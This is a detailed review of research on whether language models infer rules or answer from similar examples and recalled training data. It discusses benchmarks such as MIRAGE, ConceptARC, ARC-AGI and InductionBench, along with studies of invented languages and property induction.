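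On lists of five numbers, Llama 3 8B showed no such gap. With five solved problems in the prompt, it stated 31% of the rules and predicted 27% of the new cases. After training on 8,000 list problems, it stated 89% of the rules and predicted 82% of the new cases.

People also find it hard to put rules into words. In the study of grid puzzles by Beger and colleagues, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's correct answers. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) describes a version of GPT-3 that was trained to sort texts into two groups but was poor at explaining how it did so. The training may have only added a simple final step that converts the model's internal numbers into a label, which would leave the model with nothing it could put into words. The paper does not test this explanation.

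Li and colleagues considered a related objection, that a model may find it easier to guess an output than a rule. They took 100 puzzles with three observations each and changed one observation in each puzzle so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's score fell from 50% to 13% for inferring rules and from 66% to 15% for predicting outputs. Claude 3.5's score fell from 37% to 7% for rules and from 65% to 22% for outputs. Because scores on both tasks fell to a similar degree, they concluded that predicting an output is no easier than inferring a rule.

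This control shows that the models' predictions depended on the observations, so they weren't guessing blindly. But it doesn't measure how hard it is for a model to write down a rule it has already found. The results also fit badly with the simplest version of neighbour-based answering, in which a model uses only the nearest of three observations. Changing one observation at random would then affect about a third of the model's answers, but GPT-4o lost 77% of its accuracy on cases and Claude 3.5 lost 66%. The models were probably comparing the observations with one another, as a solver looking for a common rule would.

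### How many observations each task needs

Li and colleagues also gave the models increasing numbers of observations of the same rule. They noted when each model first stated the rule correctly and when it first predicted a particular new case correctly. In most of the 100 puzzles, the correct prediction came first. They argue that this couldn't happen if a model were using a rule, because it would need to find the rule before applying it.

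But even a perfect reasoner would often predict the case correctly before identifying the rule. In the worked example with three candidate rules, "A+C" and "B+C" give the same output for [4,4,2] and have a combined probability of 0.8 after the first observation. A perfect Bayesian would therefore predict that case correctly after one observation, but would need another to tell which of the two rules was right. The experiment also counts the first correct prediction even if it was lucky.

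### Changing the form of the puzzle

A model that has found an abstract rule should be able to apply it when the puzzle looks different. Li and colleagues showed models observations in one form and asked for a prediction in another. For example, a model might see lists of numbers and then get a question about chairs, tables and pens. The models did best when the form stayed the same. They transferred rules between lists and code, which look alike, better than between either of these and stories.

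Training gave a similar result. Llama 3 8B, trained on lists, predicted 80% of the cases in code but only 24% in stories. It stated only 34% of the rules in code, so whatever it had learned about stating rules depended on the format.

These results are good evidence that the models' rules, if they had any, were not fully abstract, but they don't show that the models had no rules. The stories were difficult even without a change of form. With three quantities, GPT-4o correctly predicted 37% of the cases when both the observations and the question were stories, compared with 68% when both were lists.

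### Near and far observations

The most direct evidence that models answer from similar examples comes from varying how similar the observations are to the new input. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference in any position, so [3,3,7] and [3,4,7] are 1 apart. In the experiment below, near observations were within 1 of the new input in every position, and far observations differed from it by more than 1 in every position. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for lists of five numbers.

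| Number of observations | GPT-4o, near | GPT-4o, random | GPT-4o, far | Claude 3.5, near | Claude 3.5, random | Claude 3.5, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 52 | 46 | 76 | 49 | 50 |
| 5 | 84 | 66 | 49 | 90 | 68 | 60 |
| 8 | 86 | 76 | 61 | 89 | 78 | 66 |

Three observations near the test case helped GPT-4o about as much as eight random ones. The same pattern appeared in stories, code and strings, and near observations also helped the two Llama models.

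However, near observations are very rare in ordinary MIRAGE puzzles. If the digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, a random observation has a 28% chance of being within 1 of the new input in any given position, but only about a 0.2% chance (0.28 to the fifth power) of being that close in all five. GPT-4o therefore can't have scored 66% with five random observations by adapting near ones. It may have used similarities in single positions, since about 81% of random observations are close in at least one. Its score fell to 49% when all the observations were far, which removed these similarities.

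The same arithmetic helps explain a result in the appendix. Li and colleagues tried three other measures of distance, including ordinary straight-line distance, and found that excluding neighbours by these measures made almost no difference to the scores. Few lists are close overall, so excluding them removes hardly any observations and is unlikely to change the scores much. Li and colleagues took the result as support for their own measure.

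A solver that uses rules would also do better near the observations if it hadn't yet found the right rule. Suppose it has seen only [3,3,7] → [10,10,7] and chosen "A+C" when the true rule is "B+C". The two rules give the same answer whenever A and B are equal, which happens in a third of the inputs within 1 of [3,3,7] but only a tenth of all inputs. A Bayesian solver that weighs several rules that fit the observation would also do better near it, because the rules all agree on the observation itself and tend to disagree more as the inputs get further from it.

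Sun and Saparov similarly found that, in their invented worlds of categories, solved examples helped slightly more when they had as many levels of categories as the new problem than when they were simpler. They note that this is consistent with in-context learning imitating Bayesian inference. But a solver that adapts the most similar example would also benefit from examples with the same number of levels.

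Uncertainty about the rule is a weaker explanation for the results with eight observations. All five of MIRAGE's operations multiply the inputs by constants and add the results, possibly with another constant. With five inputs, each output has six unknown constants, which eight random observations are nearly always enough to determine. A perfect reasoner would then know the rule and do equally well with near and far observations. GPT-4o still did 25 points better with eight near observations than with eight far ones. It may have been considering rules that the observations had already ruled out, but it was not using the correct rule consistently.

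Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's success on one new case extended to others. When GPT-4o was given observations close to a new case and got that case right, it could also correctly answer more than 90% of the cases within a distance of 1 from it. Its accuracy fell for cases further away, to about 50% in one setting where they could be anywhere. This is too low for a model that always infers the rule and rather high for one that only adapts nearby observations, so GPT-4o may have done both.

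Li and colleagues' last experiment supports the view that models use both rules and similar examples. They took cases that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had got right with only far observations, and asked the models to state a rule and apply it. Both got 74% right on average. Li and colleagues conclude that models rely more on rules when there is no similar example to use, but they don't give the equivalent figure for near observations, so the evidence for this comparison is incomplete.

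### A test in which the two methods give different answers

In MIRAGE, a solver that uses the rule and one that adapts a neighbouring example can give the same correct answer. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a test in which the two solvers answer differently. For example, suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", a blue square is called "wug", and the solver has to name a blue circle. The simplest rule is that colour determines the name, which gives "wug". But the blue circle is equally similar to the blue square ("wug") and the red circle ("dax"), so a solver that relies on similarity should choose each name about half the time.

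They gave problems like this to a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model tended to rely on colour by default, so they compared its answers with a control in which neither colour nor shape was the better guide. Whether the simplest rule was about colour or shape, the model followed it more often than in the control, but not always. A model with 7 billion parameters relied less on the rule, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity.

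Chan and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on artificial data. These networks relied entirely on similarity when the examples were in the prompt, but after training on problems that required rules, they used rules instead. The preference for similar examples therefore depends on the training data and, among language models, on size, not just on the architecture, so results for the models of 2022 or 2024 may not hold for later ones.

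### Rules in a text game

HERO'S JOURNEY (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on rules they have to act on. The player reads accounts of earlier quests and then has to defeat a new guardian. Each guardian's class and role determine which weapon will work. In one task, the class controls the weapon's size and the role controls its colour, so only a colossal grey weapon can beat a guardian who is a ranger and a berserker. The player has to travel to a shop, buy a weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. A player who chooses the wrong weapon has to start again.

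Four of the eight tasks hide the rule for choosing a weapon, and the other four hide an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. In both groups, the guardian's class and role combine in four ways. Their effects can add up, they can control separate things, the class can decide what the role controls, or one particular role can override the class. The useful accounts contain enough information to identify the rule, but they are given along with four distracting accounts that follow no pattern. The new guardian has a combination of class and role that doesn't appear in the useful accounts.

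The score for playing multiplies the success rate by a measure of efficiency. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five options, a player scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second and 0 on the fifth, which gives little credit for finding the answer by trial and error. For the other score, the player states the rule and a language model grades the statement from 0 to 2. Zheng and colleagues then convert this grade to a scale from 0 to 1.

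The six models tested were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and four open-weight models. On average, people scored 64 out of 100 at playing and 71 at stating the rule, compared with 51 and 41 for the best model, GPT-OSS-120B. The human scores are rough because they come from only seven people, who each had one version of each task. The models could write at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, which may have lowered their scores, and none was among the largest commercial models.

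The lead in playing comes entirely from the tasks with an extra step. On the weapon tasks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 71 for playing. People averaged 68, partly because they lost points by mistyping names or going to the wrong place. But on the same tasks, the model scored 47 for stating the rule, against 79 for people. This gap between playing and stating the rule is the same kind as in MIRAGE, in a model that plays about as well as people do.

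To test whether the models needed the rule, Zheng and colleagues varied how much of the necessary evidence the accounts contained. On four of the eight tasks, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B generally rose until there was enough evidence to identify the rule, then levelled off, even when the evidence was doubled. A model that relied on similar examples might be expected to keep improving, because more accounts would give it more to compare with, so this result suggests that the models answered from a rule.

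On other tasks, the models seem to have copied weapons from the accounts. When the class decided whether the role controlled the weapon's size or its colour, both models did better with part of the evidence than with all of it. Their scores followed the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those in the accounts, which can be higher with fewer accounts because there are fewer weapons to pick from. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 60 for playing on the weapon task with an overriding role but 0 for stating the task's rule.

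Some of the lost points come from having to play the game rather than from failing to find the rule. GPT-5.4-mini scored about 10 points higher on the weapon tasks and 27 points higher on the extra-step tasks when it only had to name the answer.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also consistently use a rule that isn't the one the puzzle's designer intended. Beger and colleagues looked for such cases in ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about simple concepts such as "above and below". They sorted the stated rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fit all the examples, and incorrect ones that don't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that came with each kind of rule. The models saw the grids as numbers and could run Python code, while people saw coloured images.

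| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Their overall accuracy was close, at 76% for o3 and 73% for people. But some of the human rules were missing or unclear, and the 7% figure counts none of these as unintended or incorrect. Excluding them raises the figure to about 9%, and if all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People are probably better at finding the intended rules, but how much better is uncertain. The study also has no rules for the puzzles that people got wrong.

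Many unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3 looked for the colour with the largest number and recoloured the cells above it. The rule worked because the colour that mattered happened to have the larger number in both examples. People couldn't have made this mistake because they never saw the numbers. In another puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack and chose the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. The rule fitted every example but would fail if the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than another shape in the stack did.

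Both are general rules, not ways of answering from the most similar example. They would give definite answers for new grids, and the examples don't rule them out. The models' priors differ from people's. Some other rules were closer to answering from the most similar example. In a puzzle about completing shapes, for instance, o3's rule described a separate case for each example, with no principle connecting them.

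If a model relies on the numbers, replacing them should lower its score. Beger and colleagues tested this on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of similar puzzles. They replaced the numbers with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. The model still solved most of the puzzles, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues suggest that it had come to depend too heavily on the numbers during training and may have been using numerical shortcuts.

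The models' rules also varied between attempts. Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of the puzzles. A single stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle.

A rule that fits the examples by coincidence will work on some new inputs and fail on others. This may partly explain why, in the grid puzzles by Mondorf and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B got at least one of the ten test inputs right in 93% of puzzles but rarely got all ten right. The model did pick up something more general than the look of the grids, since its internal activity was more similar for puzzles that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. This remained true when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, but they did not test whether the model uses this information to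 answer.

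## How much apparent induction is recall from training?

A model can also answer correctly without using the examples in the prompt, because it learned the answer in training. If a user types 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and asks for the next number, any current model will answer 13. It may have inferred that each number is the sum of the two before it, but the Fibonacci sequence appears in so many books and web pages that the model may simply be recalling how it continues.

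Researchers often call recall from training "memorising", but they also use that word for a model that repeats an example from its prompt. Recall draws on the model's weights, so changing the examples may not stop it, but using material that didn't exist during training will. New material doesn't prevent copying from the prompt, which includes neighbour-based answering, because the model still has examples to copy.

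Some behaviour falls between induction and recall. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes an experiment on GPT-J, the model that Yang and colleagues used to propose rules. The experiment compared GPT-J's judgments with people's on how English turns adjectives into nouns by adding an ending, as in "happiness". GPT-J couldn't recall the noun for an unfamiliar word, so it relied heavily on analogies with similar words, much as people do, rather than on a strict rule. Those similar words came from its training, not the prompt.

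### Ways to block recall

The simplest check is to take the examples away and ask the question anyway. Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, did this with translation puzzles in languages that have very little written text. One puzzle uses Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island. Four of its examples are enough to show the method:

| English | Rapa Nui |
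|---|---|
| I see you | tike'a au koe |
| I hear you | ŋaro'a au koe |
| We hit the bird | pu'a tātou manu |
| We bite the bone | ŋau tātou ivi |

Only the first word changes between the first two sentences, so the verb comes first. The last two share "tātou", which must mean "we", so the subject comes second and the object last. "The bird bites you" is therefore "ŋau manu koe".

Without examples, the ten models in the study solved between 0 and 1.5% of the puzzles. With examples, the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 65.8%, so most of its correct translations clearly depended on the examples. But this check only detects answers that a model can produce from the question alone. A few sentences in a language may be enough for a model to recall grammar learned in training.

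Another method is to generate new puzzles, as Sun and Saparov did with their invented worlds. This stops a model from recalling the answer, but the model may still recall the type of rule. For example, the Caesar cipher that GPT-4 solved perfectly by writing a program used the textbook shift of three letters.

Researchers also disguise real material, keep test questions secret and search training data for the answers. Each method has its own gaps.

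### Grammar from an unnamed language

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Chen Zhang, Seth Aycock and Yusuke Miyao, November 2026) tests whether a model can identify one feature of an unnamed language's grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns, from sentences paired with their English translations. The correct answers come from Grambank, a database in which linguists have recorded the grammatical features of 2,467 languages.

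The test covered 195 languages and three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna. Even when a language's name was left out, the models could often identify it from 16 pairs of sentences. Qwen could name 59% of the languages, Gemma 66% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%.

Always choosing the most common value in Grambank would score 60.5% on 22 features that the researchers judged possible to infer from sentences. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% from the language's name alone, and adding sentences barely improved its score. The other two models gained about six points from 128 sentence pairs, mostly from the first 16.

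Zhang and colleagues then shuffled the sentences so that the translations no longer matched. With up to 128 pairs, neither this nor removing the English altogether changed the accuracy of Gemma or Qwen by more than 0.6 points. Anyone working out the grammar from the mismatched translations would have failed. The models still quoted the sentences as evidence. In one case, Gemma gave a correct answer about the grammar of Mískito, a language of Central America, but supported it with an invented match between the English word "issues" and two words from a recipe that calls for a kilogram of potatoes.

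A cipher replaced the letters to hide the languages from the models. Shuffling each language's own alphabet wasn't enough, because 87% of the languages in Latin script have a unique set of accented and special letters. The final version replaced the accents too, and the models could then name at most 4% of the languages.

After this change, the examples affected accuracy. Going from 16 to 128 pairs raised it by two to three points, and shuffling 128 pairs lowered it by five to six. Much of this apparent induction came from copying English grammar. In Hausa, a West African language, "three months" is "watanni uku", literally "months three". Qwen matched the disguised words to the English ones and then gave the English word order as the answer.

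The researchers confirmed this by replacing the English translations with translations into 14 other languages. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma classified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as if they did. Without translations, the figure was 15%. The sentences in the disguised language were the same each time, so the change must have come from the Japanese. English had seemed helpful because the correct answer for English is also correct for the disguised language on 62% of the questions.

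In a last test, Gemma and Qwen answered questions about all 195 Grambank features for 24 languages that none of the models could identify. Choosing the most common value every time would score 74.8%, and neither model beat that. On questions where the most common value was wrong, reading 16 pairs of sentences lowered Gemma's score from 41.0% to 36.7% and Qwen's from 46.6% to 35.5%. The models were defaulting to what is typical of the world's languages, even when the language they were reading was an exception.

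This last result is less conclusive than the experiment with Japanese. Nobody checked whether the sentences contained enough evidence for each feature, and no human linguist took the test for comparison. A perfect reasoner would also choose the most common value if the sentences didn't show which value was right, but having the translations in Japanese wouldn't make it do worse on the exceptions. The study also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and the models it tested had no tools for aligning words or counting word orders, which a program does more reliably than a model.

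### When a model recognises the benchmark

A model can't recall the answers to test questions that have been kept secret, but it may still recognise the kind of test. ARC-AGI, the best-known benchmark of grid puzzles, has public puzzles that show solvers the format and basic concepts, but official scores come from unpublished ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles and 120 fully private ones. The semi-private puzzles might leak because companies' models have received them through the companies' online services.

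Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that this protection is no longer enough. The official prompt presents each grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning on one puzzle, matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colours people see when they do the puzzles. The model must therefore have learned ARC's colour code in training.

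Chollet and colleagues call the problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting". The model does well on new puzzles, but only because they closely resemble the public ones, whereas in ordinary overfitting it memorises particular training examples and does badly on new ones. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had deliberately trained for the benchmark, or how much the familiarity raised scores.

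The colour code shows that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show that Gemini had seen the answer to this one. Gemini still had to work out what to do with the green and magenta cells. Its earlier exposure probably gave it a better idea of which rules to expect, as practising on the public set would for anyone. GPT-5.2 lost 14 points when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, which is the best clue to the size of this advantage, although some of the drop may have occurred because the symbols were awkward to work with.

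Training on other puzzles isn't always necessary, either. CompressARC, a tiny network that won a prize in the 2025 competition, starts with random weights and learns only from the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles by searching for the shortest description of each one. It can't recall anything, so its only prior is the one its designers built into the network and the search.

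### Following rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, set out to show that models can do more than reproduce patterns from their training data. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others. In its strong form, the idea is that a language model only recombines superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues gave models descriptions of invented languages whose rules go against these patterns and asked the models to use them.

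The study tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 32B with and without its thinking mode, OLMo 2 32B, and Llama 3 70B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 50 times for each rule.

One set of rules used pairs of letters that are very rare in English. In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. In another, it described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs in the stories that came from the list, after the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story.

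| Model | Ordinary story, no list | Ordinary story, with list | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

If the models had only been copying unusual text from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. They were similar only for Llama, which hardly used the pairs in either condition.

In another set, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When also told that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose less similar verbs.

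The hardest tasks were translations with 15 or more constraints. In one, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the endings gives the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but that is a weak test. The other translation task used numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt. The median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking sometimes gave the exact answer in the translation tasks.

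Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks' prompts and answers. They found only one, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts. They also used a simple statistical model of the same collections to predict how the correct translations would begin. Its top prediction was part of the correct answer in only one of 12 versions, and in that version it was in the wrong place.

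These checks can't cover the private training data of GPT-4o and Qwen. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall part of a rule the researchers had tried weeks earlier. But it is very unlikely that all five models had seen these particular languages, and the results are good evidence that the models can do more than recombine familiar text.

They are not evidence of induction, though, because the prompt stated every rule and gave no examples, so the models only had to apply the rules. The study therefore doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, which concern finding rules without having to apply them. A model may be able to follow an unfamiliar rule when it is stated, but assume a familiar one when it has to work out the rule. The Rapa Nui puzzles are better evidence that models can infer something new, because the models had to find the rules and could solve almost none of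 the puzzles without examples.

### When prior knowledge is useful

Every induction needs a prior for choosing between the rules that fit the examples, and a language model gets most of its prior from training. A test that removed all background knowledge would therefore leave the model with no way to choose.

Ramji and Ramji found that models did better at the translation puzzles when prompted to use what they knew about related languages. They asked a model to name the language's family, think of better-known relatives and write example translations in those, such as Croatian for a Montenegrin puzzle. The model then solved the puzzle using both these examples and the puzzle's own. This raised GPT-4o's score from 58.8% to 66.9%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 65.8% to 71.7% when it used examples that GPT-4o had written. A model can infer from the related languages which kinds of grammar are likely,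 as a human linguist would.

This knowledge becomes a problem when it outweighs the observations. Gemma answered questions about verb order wrongly because it followed Japanese grammar even when the other language's sentences contradicted it. One way to distinguish a useful prior from recall is to change the observations and see whether the answer changes as it should. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the translations of undisguised languages, the models' accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the models were mostly recalling what they already knew.

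### If robins have it, do all birds?

Psychologists have long studied how people use background knowledge in induction. In one task, property induction, they tell someone that robins have an unfamiliar property, such as sesamoid bones, and ask how likely sparrows, or all birds, are to have it too. The person can't recall the answer, but what they know about birds makes some conclusions more plausible than others.

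*Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models* found in 2022 that GPT-3 matched people on some effects that depend on similarity, but not on those that need more theoretical understanding. Han, Ransom and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023). They asked 110 people and both models to pick the stronger argument in each pair, using 792 pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles. The pairs tested 11 effects that psychologists had described in 1990.

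GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its answers often seemed to depend on the order of the arguments. GPT-4's answers largely matched people's. It rated a property of robins as more likely to extend to sparrows than to geese, and robins as better evidence about all birds than penguins are. Its answers differed most clearly from people's when an added premise should weaken the conclusion.

For example, people tend to find "flies have the property, so bees have it" stronger than "flies and orangutans have the property, so bees have it". This can be perfectly rational. Suppose that, after learning about flies, someone considers four possibilities:

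| Which animals have the property | After flies | After flies and orangutans | Would bees have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects only | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| All animals | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A few unrelated kinds, including flies and orangutans | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Flies only | 0.1 | 0 | No |

At first the probability that bees have the property is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The orangutans rule out "insects only" and "flies only", which leaves two equally likely possibilities, so the probability for bees falls to 0.5.

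On arguments like this one, with a specific conclusion, people preferred the shorter version for birds and vehicles and had no clear preference for mammals. GPT-4 strongly preferred the longer version in all three groups, often with the explanation that more examples make a conclusion stronger. It did better when the conclusion was about a whole category, such as all birds. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume a helpful speaker chose the examples, and such a speaker wouldn't mention orangutans to make a point about bees. GPT-4's judgments may not have taken into account why it was given these examples.

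Agreement with people isn't always a sign of good reasoning. People sometimes rate "robins have a property, so all birds do" above "robins have a property, so ostriches do", although the first conclusion implies the second. In the arguments about birds, GPT-4 preferred the logically safer conclusion, while people showed no preference. GPT-4's training data may also have included descriptions of these effects, since they had been in the psychological literature for more than 30 years.

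These results come from models from 2022 and 2023, and no published study seems to have retested all 11 effects with current reasoning models. Later studies have tested related abilities. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that GPT-4 matched people at classifying objects by rules built from simple logical terms, although the rules it stated were longer than those of a Bayesian model.

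Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, ruled out recall by inventing eight entities and their properties. They mixed sentences about these entities into the training text of small language models. The entities formed a family tree, which the text never mentioned, and closer relatives shared more properties. The text also included "bisder chubbles bragely" but never gave this property to bisder's nearest relative, ruper. After training, the models assigned a higher probability to "ruper chubbles bragely" than to similar sentences with properties taken from more distant entities. This preference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. The models had therefore learned the categories from the text and used them to extend a property to a new case.

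The models could also do this with properties that appeared only in the prompt. If the prompt grouped the entities differently from the training text, the models followed the prompt after a few repetitions. In this small, simple setting, unlike in the experiment with Japanese translations, the prompt outweighed what the models had learned in training.

Among models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters trained on the same invented facts, the larger ones tended to memorise individual facts faster but extend properties less well, showing a weaker preference for close relatives. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that storing a category, rather than every fact separately, is more useful in a small model. Chan and colleagues had found that larger models relied more on rules, but their test put the examples in the prompt. In this experiment, most of the evidence was in the training text, and a larger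 model can store more of that text without learning a pattern.

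## What makes a rule hard for a model to find?

A model that can't recall a rule has to find it, and some rules are much harder to find than others. Artificial tests let researchers vary the rule and the observations separately. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses functions that turn one string of letters into another. Each problem includes a characteristic sample, a set of examples that is enough to identify the rule, so lack of evidence can't explain a model's failure.

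### How InductionBench works

Each function goes through a string and keeps, replaces or deletes each letter. What it does to a letter depends only on a window of k letters, made up of that letter and the k − 1 letters before it. In the smallest case, the only letters are a and b, k is 2, and the rule might be "a becomes b after b". Letters that no rule covers stay the same. Six observations identify this function:

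a → a, b → b, aa → aa, ab → ab, bb → bb, ba → bb

The first two observations show what happens to each letter at the start of a string. The other four show what happens to each letter after an a and after a b. These are the only cases when k is 2, so the six observations determine the output for every longer string. For example, baa must give bba, because b stays the same at the start of a string, an a after a b becomes b, and an a after an a stays the same.

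These six observations are the function's characteristic sample. For functions like this one, the sample contains every string of up to k letters, so it grows quickly as k increases. With a four-letter alphabet and k = 4, it has 340 strings.

InductionBench also has two classes of function in which the window covers the output instead of the input. If the rule "a becomes b after b" refers to the output, baa gives bbb, because the first a has already become b when the function reaches the second. One of these classes works through the string from left to right, as in this example, and the other works from right to left.

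The prompt gives the class, k, the alphabet and the observations, and asks for the shortest set of rules. Hua and colleagues score the answer in three ways:

- Recall is the share of the true rules that the model found.
- Precision is the share of the model's rules that are true.
- Compatibility is 1 if the model's rules reproduce every observation in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model finds the correct rule, "a becomes b after b", but adds a false one that deletes b after a. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2, but its compatibility is 0 because the false rule turns ab into a. If the model instead gives two narrower rules, "a becomes b after ab" and "a becomes b after bb", all three scores are 0. Hua and colleagues present this pair as equivalent to the original rule, but neither narrower rule applies to ba, because nothing comes before the b.

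With four letters and k = 4, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible windows. By the paper's count, this gives 256 × 255 × 254 / 6 = 2,763,520 candidate sets of three rules. That count covers only where the rules apply. Each rule can also replace its letter with any of the three others or delete it, and these four options per rule multiply the total by 4³, to about 177 million.

### Results in a hard setting

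Hua and colleagues tested six models in this setting, giving them twice as many observations as the characteristic sample contains. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini had 0% compatibility on all three classes. Only o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored higher, with 10% on two classes and 30% on the third.

On the functions with an input window, o3-mini found 73% of the true rules, and 60% of the rules it wrote were true. GPT-4o found 10%, and only 3% of its rules were true.

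Each score is based on ten functions, so the difference between 10% and 30% is two functions. The zeros are more reliable because each model got none of 30 functions right across the three classes. A model with a 10% chance of solving each function would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time.

Compatibility is also a strict measure. Every function has at least one rule that needs the full window, and with an input window, such a rule affects only one of the 340 strings in the characteristic sample. A model that misses that rule can score 0 even if it gets the other 339 strings right.

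With five letters and k = 5, o3-mini's compatibility was 0 in every setting. At these values the characteristic sample has 3,905 strings, and the prompt contained about twice as many. The paper's subtitle, "LLMs Fail in the Simplest Complexity Class", refers to the kind of function, and even a simple kind can produce a very large problem.

### Window length, number of rules and size of alphabet

The table averages compatibility over all the settings with two to four letters. Each figure covers 270 functions and is a percentage.

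| What varies | Values | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window length (k) | 2, 3, 4 | 95, 78, 42 | 34, 12, 6 |
| Number of rules | 1, 2, 3 | 83, 70, 63 | 26, 16, 9 |
| Letters in the alphabet | 2, 3, 4 | 73, 72, 70 | 20, 17, 14 |

Longer windows lowered scores the most, followed by additional rules. Extra letters also increase the number of candidates, but they made little difference to o3-mini's scores.

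The number of candidates can't be the main reason long windows are hard. Four letters with k = 2 and two letters with k = 4 both give 16 windows, and so 560 sets of three rules by the paper's count. The characteristic samples are also similar in size, at 20 and 30 strings. Yet o3-mini's rules fitted the observations for 29 of 30 functions with the short window and only 9 of 30 with the long one. The numbers were 19 and 1 for o1-mini, and 11 and 0 for DeepSeek-V3.

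A longer window probably makes a rule harder to find because the model has to work out how much of the context matters. If an a changes after bab, the cause could be the last b, the ab or the whole bab, and the model has to compare several strings to tell which. When the window is two letters long (k = 2), only one earlier letter can matter.

Some of the errors fit this explanation. Hua and colleagues sorted the mistakes of Llama 3.3 70B, o1-mini and o3-mini. When a model missed a true rule, it had most often written nothing like it. The next most common mistake was a version whose condition was too short, which made the rule too general. Most of the false rules were unrelated to any true rule, and many of the rest were too general. Models sometimes split a rule into special cases, such as replacing "c becomes b after ab" with separate rules for aab, bab and cab. When a model had the right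 condition, it usually gave the right output.

Solved problems in the prompt helped only when the functions were simple. Adding three solved problems raised Llama 3.3 70B's compatibility from 20% to 70% for functions with two letters, k = 2, three rules and an input window, but compatibility stayed at 0% with four letters and k = 4.

### Why did more observations lower the scores?

Compatibility fell steeply as Hua and colleagues added new observations, even though the models already had enough to identify the rule. It was almost zero when the prompt had four or five times as many observations as the characteristic sample. Scores fell much less when the researchers repeated the original observations instead. They concluded that the new data confused the models more than the length of the prompt did, and that the models' inductive reasoning is fragile.

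The scoring could explain part of this. A set of rules has to reproduce every observation, so each new observation, unlike a repeated one, is another chance to fail. But for functions with an input window, this can affect only answers that break the window limit. Any set of rules that keeps to windows of k letters and fits the characteristic sample describes the correct function, so it will fit all the new observations.

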